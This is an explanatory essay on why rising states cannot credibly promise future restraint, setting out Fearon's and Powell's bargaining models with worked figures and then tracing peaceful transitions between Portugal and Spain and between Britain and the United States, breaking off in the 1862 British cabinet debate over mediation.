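# How peaceful power transitions managed the inability to commit to future restraint

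## Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

A power transition occurs when one state grows until it overtakes, or nearly overtakes, the leading state. The state that gains relative power is the rising state and the one that loses it is the declining state, though it may still be growing in absolute terms. Some transitions have ended in great wars. A peaceful power transition occurs without a war between the two states, and the standard example is the long passage of leadership from Britain to the United States.

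Realist scholars, who explain relations between states chiefly by the distribution of power, have often expected a leading state in decline to launch a preventive war, fighting now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. But as *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* observes, power shifts have led to war only some of the time.

An influential explanation of why power transitions lead to war is that a rising state cannot bind itself to future restraint. To avoid an attack, it would gladly promise not to use its advantage, once it is stronger, to threaten the other state's survival or basic interests. The promise is not credible because of a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would gain by breaking it later and nothing can stop it. Monarchies and industrial empires faced this problem, and it would return in a more severe form if artificial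 intelligence shifted power between states faster than shipyards and steel mills ever did.

### Why war is a puzzle

War kills people and destroys property, so both sides know beforehand that they will have less to share when it ends. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treated this as the central puzzle in explaining war between states with clear-headed leaders. He asked why they do not agree in advance on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce and avoid the losses.

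In his example, two parties must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. The $40 they jointly save by not fighting is the bargaining surplus. It comes from the costs of war, so it exists whatever the odds of victory. Even a party that is sure to lose has something to bargain with, because beating it would still cost its opponent $20.

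Several familiar explanations of war do not explain why states fight when they could settle. States live in anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above them to enforce agreements. Fearon grants that anarchy lets states use force, but asks why they would choose war over a less destructive settlement. Expecting to gain more from a war than it loses also doesn't explain why a government would fight, because a settlement could give it the same gain without the losses.

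Fearon found two convincing explanations for why rational states fight rather than settle. In the first, states have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to exaggerate, so they misjudge what the other will accept. In the second, they know each other's strength and resolve but still cannot settle, because one of them would have an incentive to break the deal. He also allowed a third possibility, an issue that cannot be divided, such as which prince sits on a throne, though he doubted that it explained many wars. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that this third possibility is really a case of the second. Two states could always settle an indivisible issue by a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the damage. They don't, because the loser could refuse to accept the result.

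### Preventive war as a broken promise

Fearon argued that a declining state may go to war because it cannot trust a rising state's promises. A rising state that will be much stronger next year does not want war now, while it is weak, and would concede a great deal to avoid one. But the concessions have to continue after the balance of power has shifted. By then the rising state can and will demand better terms, because the other side would do worse in a war. A commitment is credible when others expect it to be kept because breaking it would be impossible or too harmful to whoever made it. The rising state's promise fails this test, since it would lose little and gain much by breaking it. The declining state foresees this and may choose to fight now, while its odds are better, rather than accept the terms it expects later.

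In this account, the states agree about their relative power, know each other's aims, and would both rather avoid the costs of war. Neither is malicious. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have landed an army in the United States, but it would have gained great leverage through oil. A rising state's promise never to attack therefore does not address the declining state's fear, since a state that can win a war usually gets its way without attacking.

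Fearon's longer example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where Slav nationalism threatened the Habsburg empire from within. Russia might have promised to leave the Balkans alone. According to Fearon, such a promise was not worth proposing because it was plainly unenforceable. Whatever Russia intended at the time, once it was stronger it would have found Austria giving way and pressed on. He did not claim that this logic produced the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear of Russian growth mainly made them readier to risk war. Scholars still apply the argument to recent wars, and *Putin's Preventive War* finds Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine consistent with it.

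The declining state cannot commit to its future actions either. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not fall and it would have no reason to fight this year. But next year, the worse terms will still be better than a war with worse odds, so it will accept them.

### How large a shift has to be

Fearon's argument explains how a shift in power can cause war, but most shifts do not, so the size of the shift must matter. Powell's model shows how size matters. Two states divide a flow of benefits, such as a territory that yields income worth 1 in every period. They discount future income by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each period they must wait. If δ is 0.9, income one period away is worth nine tenths of the same income today, and the whole endless flow is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. A patient state has a δ close to 1.

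Either state can go to war at any time, and a war settles the matter for good. The winner takes the whole flow, the loser gets nothing, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the flow. In the first period the rising state would win with probability p. In the second its chance jumps to p + D, and it stays there. A declining state that fights at once wins with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is

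(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

The alternative is peace, and the rising state will be as generous as it can. In the first period it can hand over everything, which is worth 1. From the second period on there is a limit. The rising state could then secure, on average, (p + D)(1 − d) in each period by fighting, and it will never settle for less than that. A promise to take a smaller share has no force, however sincerely its leaders mean it today. The declining state can therefore count on no more than 1 − (p + D)(1 − d) in each later period, and the best peace on offer is worth

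1 + δ[1 − (p + D)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ).

The declining state attacks if the first expression exceeds the second. To compare them, multiply both by 1 − δ and let δ approach 1. The single period of generosity then counts for almost nothing against the endless future after it, and what remains is (1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + D)(1 − d). The terms in p cancel, which leaves

D(1 − d) > d.

Patient states fight when the amount the rising state can get by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the benefits that peace saves in each period. Even the whole surplus is then too small to compensate the declining state for what it will lose. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, had already found the same mechanism behind revolutions and other costly conflicts inside states.

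Suppose war destroys a fifth of the flow (d = 0.2) and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 30 to 60 percent. At today's odds, a war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period to the declining state and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the rising one, so a permanent split of 0.60 and 0.40 would leave both better off. But after the shift, a war is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the rising state, which would no longer accept 0.40. The declining state could then get at most 0.52, less than the 0.56 it can expect from fighting now. If the rising state's chance went only to 50 percent, the declining state could keep as much as 0.60 and would have no reason to fight.

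Rearranged, the condition is D > d/(1 − d), which gives a threshold for every level of destruction.

| Share of the flow that war destroys (d) | One-period shift above which patient states fight |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 5 percentage points |
| 10% | about 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | about 43 points |
| 40% | about 67 points |
| 50% | 100 points, so no shift is large enough |

The formula does not include the starting odds, so a jump from 10 to 40 percent is as dangerous as one from 40 to 70, even though the rising state is still the weaker side after the first. With d at 0.2, a move from 45 to 55 percent gives no cause for war, even though the rising state overtakes its rival. The speed of the change strains the peace, and the moment of overtaking has no special importance.

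### What the threshold assumes

A "period" in the model is the time between one chance to bargain or fight and the next. If a 30-point shift takes ten years and the two states can renegotiate every year, each step is about 3 points. If the shift comes from a single weapon that enters service before anyone can renegotiate, the step is the full 30 points. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes with a two-round version of the model, divides one shift over several rounds of bargaining and shows that with enough rounds each step becomes small enough to accommodate. This is why scholars usually say that large, rapid shifts are the dangerous ones, though Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that slow but persistent shifts can also end in war.

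In the example above, the declining state attacks only if it is patient enough, with δ above roughly 0.92. With δ at 0.9, receiving everything for one period makes up for the poorer peace that follows, so the rising state can prevent an attack by conceding that much. A shift above the threshold is therefore sufficient for war if the states are patient enough. Staying below the threshold removes this cause of war but not others, such as bluff and misjudgement.

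The thresholds also depend on how one counts the damage. Powell's d is a share of all future benefits, which treats the losses of war as permanent. Fearon's earlier model gives each side a fixed, one-time loss. In his formula, a very patient declining state will attack over almost any jump in its rival's power, because a one-time loss is negligible compared with an endless future. Real wars fall between the two, since countries rebuild, though not completely. To the extent that they do rebuild, the figures in the table are too reassuring.

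Uncertainty about its future can also keep a declining state from attacking. Slantchev points out that a state which may face either a steep decline or a mild one might well take its chances with peace if it thinks the mild one is likely enough. Here optimism about the future favors peace, whereas in the usual account wars begin because both sides are too optimistic about the fighting.

### Where remedies enter the model

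The most direct remedy is to make the shift smaller. Arms limits do this by holding down D. If a treaty on ships or missiles keeps the rising state's gain to 20 points instead of 30, then with d at 0.2 the left side of the inequality falls from 0.24 to 0.16, which removes the cause of war. This is bargaining over power, in which states negotiate over the sources of future strength (ships, bases, territory, industry) as well as the stakes in dispute. Fearon explains that a rising state can rationally give up part of its rise because doing so may avert an attack. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation" in the same way: a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. An arms treaty is itself a promise, but it helps where breaking it takes time and the parties can verify each other's compliance, so that a breach is discovered before it has changed the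 odds.

Arms limits can also make war less likely by letting both sides spend less on deterrence. Powell describes a separate route to war in which power does not shift, but deterrence is so expensive that a state would rather fight once than keep paying for it. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ready against the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

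The more destructive leaders expect a war to be, the higher d is, and the larger a power shift must be to justify fighting. As the table shows, when the expected destruction doubles from a tenth to a fifth, the threshold more than doubles, and once war would destroy half of everything, no shift can justify it. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, compared twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argued that the declining state's military strategy decides the outcome. A state that plans for a war of manoeuvre expects a quick decision and is likely to fight, whereas one that can only plan for attrition lets the shift pass. Twelve cases cannot settle the matter, but the argument fits the model well, since a war of attrition has a high d.

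A territorial settlement can reduce what is left to demand. These models measure the costs of war relative to the prize, and Fearon notes that when two states see little to gain from beating each other, their costs are in effect large even if neither expects much damage. Suppose that treaties settle half of what divides two states, while a war would do as much harm as before. The harm is then twice as large relative to what remains to be won. If Powell's d was 0.2, it becomes 0.4, and the threshold rises from 25 points to about 67. This holds only while the settled half stays settled, so a border that the stronger side can reopen at will still counts as part of the prize. Some concessions also make the receiver stronger and so add to D.

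Powell's model does not include institutions, but they can be added to it. A binding institution is a standing body or treaty that gives the weaker side a lasting say in, or check on, what the stronger side does. It restrains the stronger side through what that side would lose by leaving. Call that loss k, as a share of the flow in each period. The rising state will then accept up to k less than it could get by force, so the declining state can count on k more, and war requires D(1 − d) > d + k. In the earlier example, 0.24 against 0.20, a k of 0.05 is enough to keep the peace. An alliance between the two states can have the same effect if the rising state needs the ally for something else. However, k may be small when it matters most. Slantchev notes that the threat to withhold future cooperation can enforce many agreements, but does much less where one side could hope to settle things permanently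 by force.

The remaining remedy is for the declining state to believe that its rival will ask for much less than it could get, because the two have similar institutions or compatible aims, or because the rival has no interest in what the declining state cares about most. This relaxes the model's assumption that a state takes everything its power allows, under which any promise of restraint is empty. A shift in power of any size then need not lead to war. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* offers some support. It finds that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, and that declining democracies have accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces, depending on the kind of regime they faced.

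It is hard to know when to believe a rising state's claim that its aims are limited, because a state with large ambitions also has reason to sound modest. A costly signal, an act that a state with different intentions would be unwilling to take, is better evidence. Even then, the state's aims can change after the balance of power shifts, and other states can misjudge them. Powell recounts that in the 1930s Britain and France made increasingly large concessions in the hope of satisfying Germany. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain grew confident that Germany wanted more than Britain was willing to concede.

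### The transitions that passed without war

A power transition counts as peaceful when one state overtakes another, or comes close to it, and the two do not fight each other over the change. This definition does not explain why they did not fight. Some shifts may have been too small or too slow to create a commitment problem, and a treaty signed in such a case deserves little credit for the peace.

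Portugal and Spain divided the Atlantic by treaty between 1479 and 1529, as Spain grew into the larger empire. Britain and the United States ended their last war in 1814 and spent the decades to 1872 settling borders and claims while the American economy caught up. From 1895 to 1906 Britain gave way to the United States in the Americas. Between 1921 and 1936 the two limited their navies together with Japan. This case counts as peaceful only between Britain and the United States, because Japan left the treaty system and was at war with both by the end of 1941. The United States replaced Britain as the leading power between 1940 and 1958, when the two were allies and Britain owed the United States money. After 1945 West Germany recovered its strength among neighbours whom Germany had recently invaded. The Soviet Union, which had once seemed close to overtaking the United States, declined and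 broke up without starting a war against it.

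## Portugal and Spain divide the Atlantic, 1479–1529

For most of the fifteenth century, Portugal led Europe in ocean exploration. Its captains worked their way down the coast of West Africa, then called Guinea, and brought home gold. In 1455 and 1456, papal decrees called bulls reserved to Portugal all trade and conquest south of Cape Bojador, on the Saharan coast, as far as the Indies. Castile, the larger kingdom next door, claimed Guinea anyway, but quarrels over its throne and wars with the Muslim kingdom of Granada kept it busy.

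In 1469 Isabella, a claimant to the throne of Castile, married Ferdinand, the heir to Aragon. Their union promised to create a state much stronger than Portugal. After Isabella took the throne, King Afonso V of Portugal invaded Castile in 1475, became betrothed to her rival Juana and called himself king of Castile. He acted from both ambition and fear of the union, so Portugal's first response to its neighbour's rise was close to a preventive war. The fighting spread to the ocean, where Castilian ships traded in Guinea and the Portuguese helped the Canary Islanders resist Castile. Afonso failed to win the crown, and the union he had opposed became what historians call Spain.

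### The bargain of Alcáçovas

In September 1479 envoys signed a peace in the Portuguese town of Alcáçovas. Ferdinand and Isabella kept Castile and the Canary Islands. In return, they promised never to disturb Portugal in Guinea and its gold mines, in the Azores, Madeira and the Cape Verde Islands, or in any islands yet to be found from the Canaries "down toward Guinea" (text in Davenport 1917, *European Treaties bearing on the History of the United States*). They also left the conquest of Fez, in Morocco, to Portugal.

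The negotiators tried to make these promises binding. A side that broke the treaty would owe the other 300,000 gold doblas, and the treaty would stay in force whether or not it paid. Both sides swore not to ask the Pope to release them from their oaths, or to use a release if he offered one. A companion treaty betrothed Afonso's grandson to the daughter of Ferdinand and Isabella, and the children were to grow up together near the border until they could marry. *An Offensive Realist Explanation for the Absence of War* (Martin González, 2026) describes this arrangement as a guarantee of compliance. In 1481 Pope Sixtus IV confirmed the article on Guinea, which put papal authority behind Castile's promise.

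The fine was the weakest of these devices. No court could collect it, and a king ready to break the treaty would hardly pay it. Putting both royal children in one household was a real commitment device, because a breach would have endangered the offender's own family. But John II, who succeeded Afonso in 1481, soon asked to end the arrangement, and the Spanish monarchs agreed. Martin González judges that war was highly likely in the months that followed.

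Portugal also acted to protect its claims itself. In April 1480 Afonso ordered his captains to seize foreign ships in the reserved waters and throw their crews into the sea. In 1482 John II built a fortress at São Jorge da Mina, on the gold coast. When he learned that an English and Spanish fleet was preparing to sail for Guinea, he protested to Ferdinand and Isabella and asked the English king to withhold his support. The project then disappears from the records. The treaty had given Portugal the region that its ships could best defend, so its safety there depended less on Spanish good faith than the treaty's wording suggests.

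### Columbus's return and the moved line

In January 1492 Ferdinand and Isabella completed the conquest of Granada, which freed their armies. That April they agreed to back Christopher Columbus's voyage west, and in keeping with the 1479 treaty they told him to stay away from La Mina. When he returned in 1493 with news of islands that he took to be part of Asia, John II claimed them under the same treaty. Portuguese chroniclers took "Guinea" in the treaty to reach as far as the Indies, though, as Davenport points out, the article does not mention the Indies.

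Both crowns prepared for war. John ordered a fleet in April 1493. By about August, Ferdinand and Isabella had a squadron in the Strait of Gibraltar, ready to cut the sea route between Portugal and Guinea if fighting began. They had also signed a treaty with France to keep it neutral. Portugal had the stronger navy, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, but no reliable ally.

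The Spanish monarchs also appealed to Pope Alexander VI, a Spaniard. In 1493 he issued several bulls that gave Castile alone the right to acquire lands, trade or sail beyond a line 100 leagues (about 320 miles) west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands. In September he added any lands in Indian waters that Castilians might reach by sailing west. John refused to accept the line and negotiated directly with Ferdinand and Isabella. On 7 June 1494 their envoys met at Tordesillas, in Castile, and moved the line to 370 leagues (roughly 1,200 miles) west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal would have everything east of the line and Spain everything west of it.

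John had good reason to settle because he could give up the western islands and still expect to reach the Indies, the greater prize, by sailing round Africa. Martin González notes that the Portuguese knew Columbus had not reached the Indies, and a Portuguese captain, Bartolomeu Dias, had already rounded the Cape of Good Hope in 1488.

When the crowns agreed on the line at Tordesillas, neither knew what lay on its side, so the bargain resembled the lottery that Powell imagined in place of a war. Some people now propose dividing the gains from AI in the same way, by agreeing on shares before anyone knows what they are worth. Vasco da Gama reached India for Portugal in 1498, and in 1500 Pedro Álvares Cabral reached the coast of Brazil, which turned out to lie partly on the Portuguese side. Spain gradually discovered that its side contained most of two continents.

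Portugal accepted its loss in the Americas partly because it had gained elsewhere. If the agreement had collapsed, Spain could again have contested Guinea and the route to India, while Portugal could have contested America. Each side therefore risked losing its own gains by reopening the question. This risk is the loss from leaving that the previous section added to Powell's model, and here it arose without an institution.

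Uncertainty about where the line ran also helped. The two crowns had promised to send ships with pilots and astrologers within ten months to fix the line, but the expedition never took place. Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* notes that the agreement did not specify how to identify the meridian, which would have required an exact measure of longitude. Modern accounts still disagree about its position. The encyclopedia entry *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)* puts it between 48 and 49 degrees west, while others put it near 46. Neither crown could easily accuse the other of crossing a line that nobody could locate, at least while their ships stayed far apart.

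### Paying for the Moluccas

Portuguese and Spanish ships met again in the Moluccas, the clove-producing islands in what is now Indonesia, which the Portuguese had reached in 1512. In 1514 Pope Leo X granted Portugal whatever its sailors found by going east, even more than halfway round the earth, but neither government treated the grant as final. Both assumed that the Tordesillas line continued round the globe, so they disputed which side of it the islands were on. Talks began in 1522, and a conference at Badajoz in 1524 ended without a decision.

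In April 1529 the two crowns stopped trying to measure where the Moluccas lay and signed a treaty at Zaragoza. Charles V, King of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, pledged all his rights in the islands to Portugal for 350,000 ducats and accepted a new line 17 degrees east of them. The Cortes, the assembly of Castile, opposed the deal. But Charles had been fighting France in Italy and his family faced the Ottomans in central Europe, and he valued the money more than a distant claim he could not prove.

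A cash payment helps with a commitment problem because the receiver does not have to trust the payer once the money has arrived. The payer, however, must still trust the receiver to stay away. Portugal paid, but Spain did not fully honour the bargain and kept the Philippines, which lay on the Portuguese side of the new line. Portugal accepted this loss without a war, perhaps because it still had the cloves.

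### What held the two crowns to the division

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which summarises the cases behind the political scientist Graham Allison's book on rising and ruling powers, gives several reasons why the crowns did not fight in the 1490s. Both remembered the war of the 1470s, which neither had won decisively. John knew that Portugal could hardly afford another, and Spain had just paid for the conquest of Granada. Above all, the case file argues, both kings feared excommunication because it would have damaged their legitimacy as Catholic monarchs, which mattered more to them than the balance of power.

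Memories of the last war and empty treasuries discouraged fighting but did not bind anyone. In the model, they raise the expected cost of war only while they last, and a treasury can refill and a new king may not remember the war. A declining state that expects its rival to recover also has more reason to fight while the rival is weak, as Spain was in 1493. Portugal did not attack because it was short of money and allies too.

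The Pope is the better candidate for a commitment device, because an outside authority that could punish either king for breaking his word would make the rising state's promise of restraint credible. Popes did support the bargains, but they were poor guarantors. The popes of the 1450s had reserved the way to the Indies for Portugal, Alexander opened part of it to Castile in 1493, and Leo turned back towards Portugal in 1514. Martin González argues that the papacy behaved as an Italian power with its own interests rather than as a neutral arbiter. He takes the number and repeated revision of the 1493 bulls as a sign that Spain was negotiating with Rome.

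John's conduct also counts against the idea that fear of Rome settled the matter. He rejected the papal line and got a better one, which the two crowns adopted without waiting for the Pope's approval. No pope confirmed it until Julius II did so in 1506, twelve years later. The oath at Alcáçovas is further evidence against the idea, because the parties worried that a pope might excuse a breach. Papal censure probably gave both kings a reason to present their claims as lawful and to prefer negotiation, but there is little sign that it forced either to keep a bargain he wanted to break.

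Marriage did more to tie the crowns together, though mostly by giving Spain influence over Portugal. Prince Afonso, the grandson in the 1479 betrothal, died in 1491. His widow later married King Manuel I, John's successor, and when she died Manuel married her sister. Spain made the expulsion of Jews and Muslims from Portugal a condition of Manuel's first marriage. He complied, and most of those affected converted or left. Portugal, the declining state, kept the peace by making concessions at home, which did terrible harm to people who had no part in the rivalry. The episode closely fits Fearon's point that a state able to win a war usually gets its way without attacking.

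The separation itself seems to have done the most to keep the peace. Portuguese ships went south and east while Spanish ships went west, and for long periods they had nothing to fight over. Trouble returned wherever the two spheres touched. In 1501 Portugal tried and failed to take Mers el-Kebir, a North African port whose conquest a papal bull had reserved for Spain. In 1509 the two crowns agreed at Sintra on a more exact boundary along that coast, but a year later Ferdinand was gathering ships and troops to attack Fez, which belonged to the Portuguese share. The Moluccas, as described above, were the next point of contact. Separation removed occasions for war and reduced what each crown could gain from one, but it could not bind a stronger Spain to restraint.

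### Whether this was a power transition

The Belfer Center lists the rivalry, with Portugal as the ruling power and Spain as the rising one, among the four of its sixteen cases that ended without war. Martin González thinks this is a misreading. Neither kingdom led a Europe that also included France, the Ottoman Empire and the Holy Roman Empire, and the balance between the two shifted more than once while both gained on everyone else. He notes that Feng treats the Treaty of Tordesillas as an agreement by two powers to dominate together. On this view, the treaty divided spheres between neighbours who had other enemies.

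Events support him on the importance of those enemies. When Manuel protested in 1510 against the planned attack on Fez, Ferdinand insisted on his right to proceed. A new war with France over Italy stopped him. Without the French, the Iberian peace might have ended then, despite the treaties.

His own explanation is less convincing. He compares the two crowns' actions with the strategies listed by John Mearsheimer, a realist who holds that great powers seek as much relative power as they safely can. The list includes threats, alliances, arming, appeasement and leaving others to fight a rival, so almost anything short of war fits it. The conclusion that both crowns "repeatedly found better options than war" restates Fearon's puzzle without explaining why they could agree on one of those options and trust it.

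Portugal had led in ocean trade and empire, the field at stake, and Spain was gaining on it there, so whether Portugal led all of Europe matters little for that question. Spain was also a real threat to Portugal. In the crisis over John's succession, between 1493 and 1495, Spain threatened war and probably put troops on the border to support its preferred heir, Manuel, whom John finally named.

The more serious doubt is about how fast power shifted. Columbus's return changed the two crowns' expectations overnight, but the balance of power changed more slowly than the case file's phrase "almost overnight" suggests. Spain formed stable political and economic ties with the American mainland only through Hernán Cortés, whose expedition to Mexico began in 1519, 25 years after Tordesillas. In Powell's model, such a gradual shift gives a declining state little reason to attack. The Iberian bargains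 may therefore have passed an easier test than a rapid shift would have posed.

The crowns also shared an interest in keeping everyone else out, though it united them less reliably than the Belfer Center suggests. Francis I of France is said to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from the new lands, and French captains were already trading in Brazil. In 1536, to spare its own ships, Portugal let the French use its harbours as bases for attacks on Spanish treasure fleets. But in 1552 Spain and Portugal agreed on measures to protect their Indies fleets from French raiders.

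Spain's restraint lasted until an opportunity came. In 1580, after the Portuguese royal line failed, Philip II of Spain claimed the throne through his mother, a daughter of Manuel I, and took the country with an army. The marriages that had helped keep the peace also gave him his claim. Portugal did not regain full independence until 1668, after another war.

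## Britain and the United States settle borders and claims, 1814–1872

When Britain and the United States made peace at Ghent in December 1814, they had fought two wars in forty years. The Americans had won their independence in the first and failed to conquer Canada in the second. Britain still had the largest navy and could threaten every port on the American coast. Along the Canadian border, the Americans had more people and more industry, and their advantage was growing. The American census counted 9.6 million people in 1820 and 31.4 million in 1860. By then Britain had a little over 29 million, according to Duncan Andrew Campbell's *Letting someone else have your way* (2022).

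Canada, then a group of British colonies, was also an obvious target for the rising United States. Campbell writes that many American politicians and voters did not accept its political legitimacy and expected it to join the United States. The British remembered the War of 1812 as an opportunistic attack while they were busy fighting Napoleon. They had good reason to doubt that a stronger United States would leave Canada alone.

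### Fewer warships, more forts

During the War of 1812, control of the Great Lakes decided which army could supply itself in the interior, so both sides raced to build warships there. By the end of the war, the British had a ship on Lake Ontario more powerful than Nelson's *Victory* (Stacey 1996, *The Undefended Border*). In 1816 the American government feared that Britain meant to keep a large fleet on the lakes in peacetime, and James Monroe, the secretary of state, proposed strict limits. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, accepted them.

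Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, and Richard Rush, the acting secretary of state, made the agreement in April 1817 by exchanging notes. Under its terms, which appear in the Government of Canada's *Exchange of Notes Between the United Kingdom and the United States*, each side could keep one vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one 18-pound cannon. Both sides had to dismantle their other warships on the lakes and build no new ones. Either side could end the agreement with six months' notice.

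Rush–Bagot probably made the shift in power larger, unlike the arms limits in Powell's model. British ships on the lakes had helped save Canada in 1812, and without them the advantage would go to the United States, which had more people nearby. Americans had proposed demilitarising the border in 1782 and again in 1794, and Stacey argues that if Britain had agreed, it would have lost Canada within weeks. The British naval commander on the lakes protested in 1817 that the Americans wanted to reduce any future war to "a competition of physical force only".

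Stacey can only conjecture that London accepted because members of Parliament were complaining about military spending, Britain might well have lost a building race so far from home, and the warships laid up at Kingston offered some insurance. These reasons fit Powell's point that the cost of deterrence can become a cause of war. Monroe, by then president, told Congress in a message quoted by the History News Network that the agreement saved useless expense and, more importantly, prevented dangerous clashes between armed ships.

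Neither side kept strictly to the limits. Britain commissioned gunboats in 1838, when American sympathisers were raiding Canada to support a rebellion. In the early 1840s the United States built the *Michigan*, an iron gunboat of nearly 600 tons. Such breaches were easy to see, and neither government ended the agreement over them. The notice clause proved useful in 1864, during the American Civil War, after Confederate soldiers crossed from Canada and raided St Albans, Vermont. The United States gave notice that it would leave the agreement, but withdrew the notice before the six months were up.

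Rush–Bagot did not limit forces on land, where both governments prepared for another war. Britain spent about £1 million on the Rideau Canal, finished in 1832, so that it could supply Kingston without using the stretch of the St Lawrence River that formed the border. It also built citadels at Quebec and Halifax. Between 1816 and 1829 Congress voted more than $8 million for fortifications, but only about $200,000 went to the Canadian border. This division of the money shows that the Americans feared the British navy much more than the British army.

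### Extending the border to the Pacific

The Convention of 1818 fixed the border along the 49th parallel from the Lake of the Woods, west of Lake Superior, to the Rocky Mountains. It also defined where Americans could fish off Newfoundland and Labrador. The negotiators could not agree on the Oregon country beyond the mountains, so they left it open to people from both nations for ten years. In 1827 the two governments extended this arrangement indefinitely, but either could end it with a year's notice.

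In the east, Britain and the United States had still not agreed on the border between Maine and New Brunswick. In 1839 the dispute led to the "Aroostook War", which Stacey calls bloodless but very dangerous. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, and Lord Ashburton, a British envoy, divided the territory by treaty in 1842. The United States received somewhat more than half, and Britain kept the land it needed for an overland route between its Atlantic ports and Quebec.

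The Webster–Ashburton Treaty also let the Americans keep Rouse's Point, on the old invasion route between New York and Montreal. They had spent over $100,000 on defences there before astronomers discovered in 1818 that the site was in Canada. Two years after the treaty, the Americans began building their strongest border fort there. The concession made the United States stronger, though in defence rather than attack.

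The Oregon arrangement favoured the side with more settlers to send. James Polk became president in 1845 after his party had claimed the whole territory up to latitude 54°40′, the southern limit of Russian Alaska. Campbell writes that Robert Peel's government told Polk's administration it would fight rather than yield so much. Kori Schake, a scholar of strategy, goes further in the Henry Jackson Society's *Safe Passage* (2018), the transcript of a talk on her book about the Anglo-American transition. She says Polk backed down only when Britain began marching soldiers west and assembling a fleet to bombard East Coast cities. Polk was also in a dispute with Mexico that became a war in May 1846.

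The treaty of June 1846 extended the border along the 49th parallel to the coast and left Vancouver Island to Britain. Polk may have given up the extreme claim because Britain stood firm, but the outcome was not a British victory. American negotiators had offered the 49th parallel before, and Britain now gave up the land between that line and the Columbia River, which both countries had seriously wanted. Schake thinks Polk could have got more by waiting for American settlers to fill the territory. If she is right, Britain gained from settling the dispute promptly, because the treaty fixed its share before migration could reduce it.

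The Oregon Treaty of 1846 did not clearly define which channel formed the border near Vancouver Island. This caused more trouble than the vague line drawn at Tordesillas had caused while Spanish and Portuguese ships stayed far apart. British and American settlers both lived on San Juan Island, in the disputed waters, and in 1859 their governments sent forces there. The two sides then occupied the island jointly until an arbitrator could decide who owned it.

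### The *Trent* affair

The Civil War began in 1861, when the Southern slave states tried to leave the Union and form the Confederacy. Britain declared itself neutral. In November a Union warship stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, in international waters and seized two Confederate envoys, James Mason and John Slidell. Northerners celebrated the captain. The British government demanded the envoys' release and ordered about 11,000 troops to North America. Stacey judges that Britain and the United States were closer to war than at any time since 1814.

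Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, softened the demand by adding that Britain did not doubt the captain had acted without orders. This gave President Lincoln a way to retreat, and after some debate his cabinet released the envoys. By then ice had closed the St Lawrence, so many British reinforcements crossed New Brunswick by sleigh, on the overland route Britain had kept in 1842.

The demand was dangerous because it touched national pride, but it did not create a commitment problem, since returning two passengers left the Union no weaker in any later dispute. The affair also helped settle an older quarrel. Americans had resisted for decades letting the Royal Navy search ships flying their flag for slaves. According to Campbell, William Seward, Lincoln's secretary of state, undermined their position by arguing that the Union could have kept the envoys if they had been important enough.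 In 1862 the two countries signed a treaty that let each search the other's ships for slaves.

### The cabinet debates mediation, 1862

Schake calls the Civil War Britain's easiest opportunity to stop the American rise. A successful British or French intervention would doubtless have left a separate Confederacy and a greatly weakened Union, according to the Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Union and Confederate Diplomacy During the Civil War*. As with Spain in 1493, the danger of preventive war should have been greatest while the rising state was briefly weak.

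The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and the foreign secretary, Lord Russell, considered intervening diplomatically in the American Civil War. Their letters appear in the chapter "Russell's Mediation Plan" of *Great Britain and the American Civil War* (Adams, 1925). On 14 September 1862, after Union defeats in Virginia, Palmerston suggested that if Washington or Baltimore fell, Britain and France might recommend peace on the basis of separation. Russell wanted to offer mediation and, if the North refused, to recognise the Confederacy as an independent state. Campbell plays down Palmerston's interest, saying he would consider mediation only if the two cities fell. But on 24 September Palmerston told the chancellor of the exchequer, William Gladstone, that he and Russell fully agreed on an offer, subject to the cabinet's approval.

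News then arrived that the Union had checked the Southern advance at Antietam, in Maryland. Another minister, Lord Granville, warned Russell that if Britain recognised the South and the war went on, Britain might be unable to avoid "drifting into it". On 2 October Palmerston advised waiting for clearer news from the battlefield. He added that Northern resentment would worry Britain less in spring than in winter, when Britain was cut off from Canada and its navy could not operate so easily on the American coast.

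On 7 October Gladstone made the discussion public, declaring in a speech at Newcastle that Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, had made a nation. Most listeners assumed that Britain would recognize the Confederacy, though the cabinet had not decided to do so. Late in life Gladstone counted the speech among his worst errors (Little, 2022, *An undoubted error, the most singular and palpable*). After the speech, Russell asked his colleagues to consider a European proposal for a truce.

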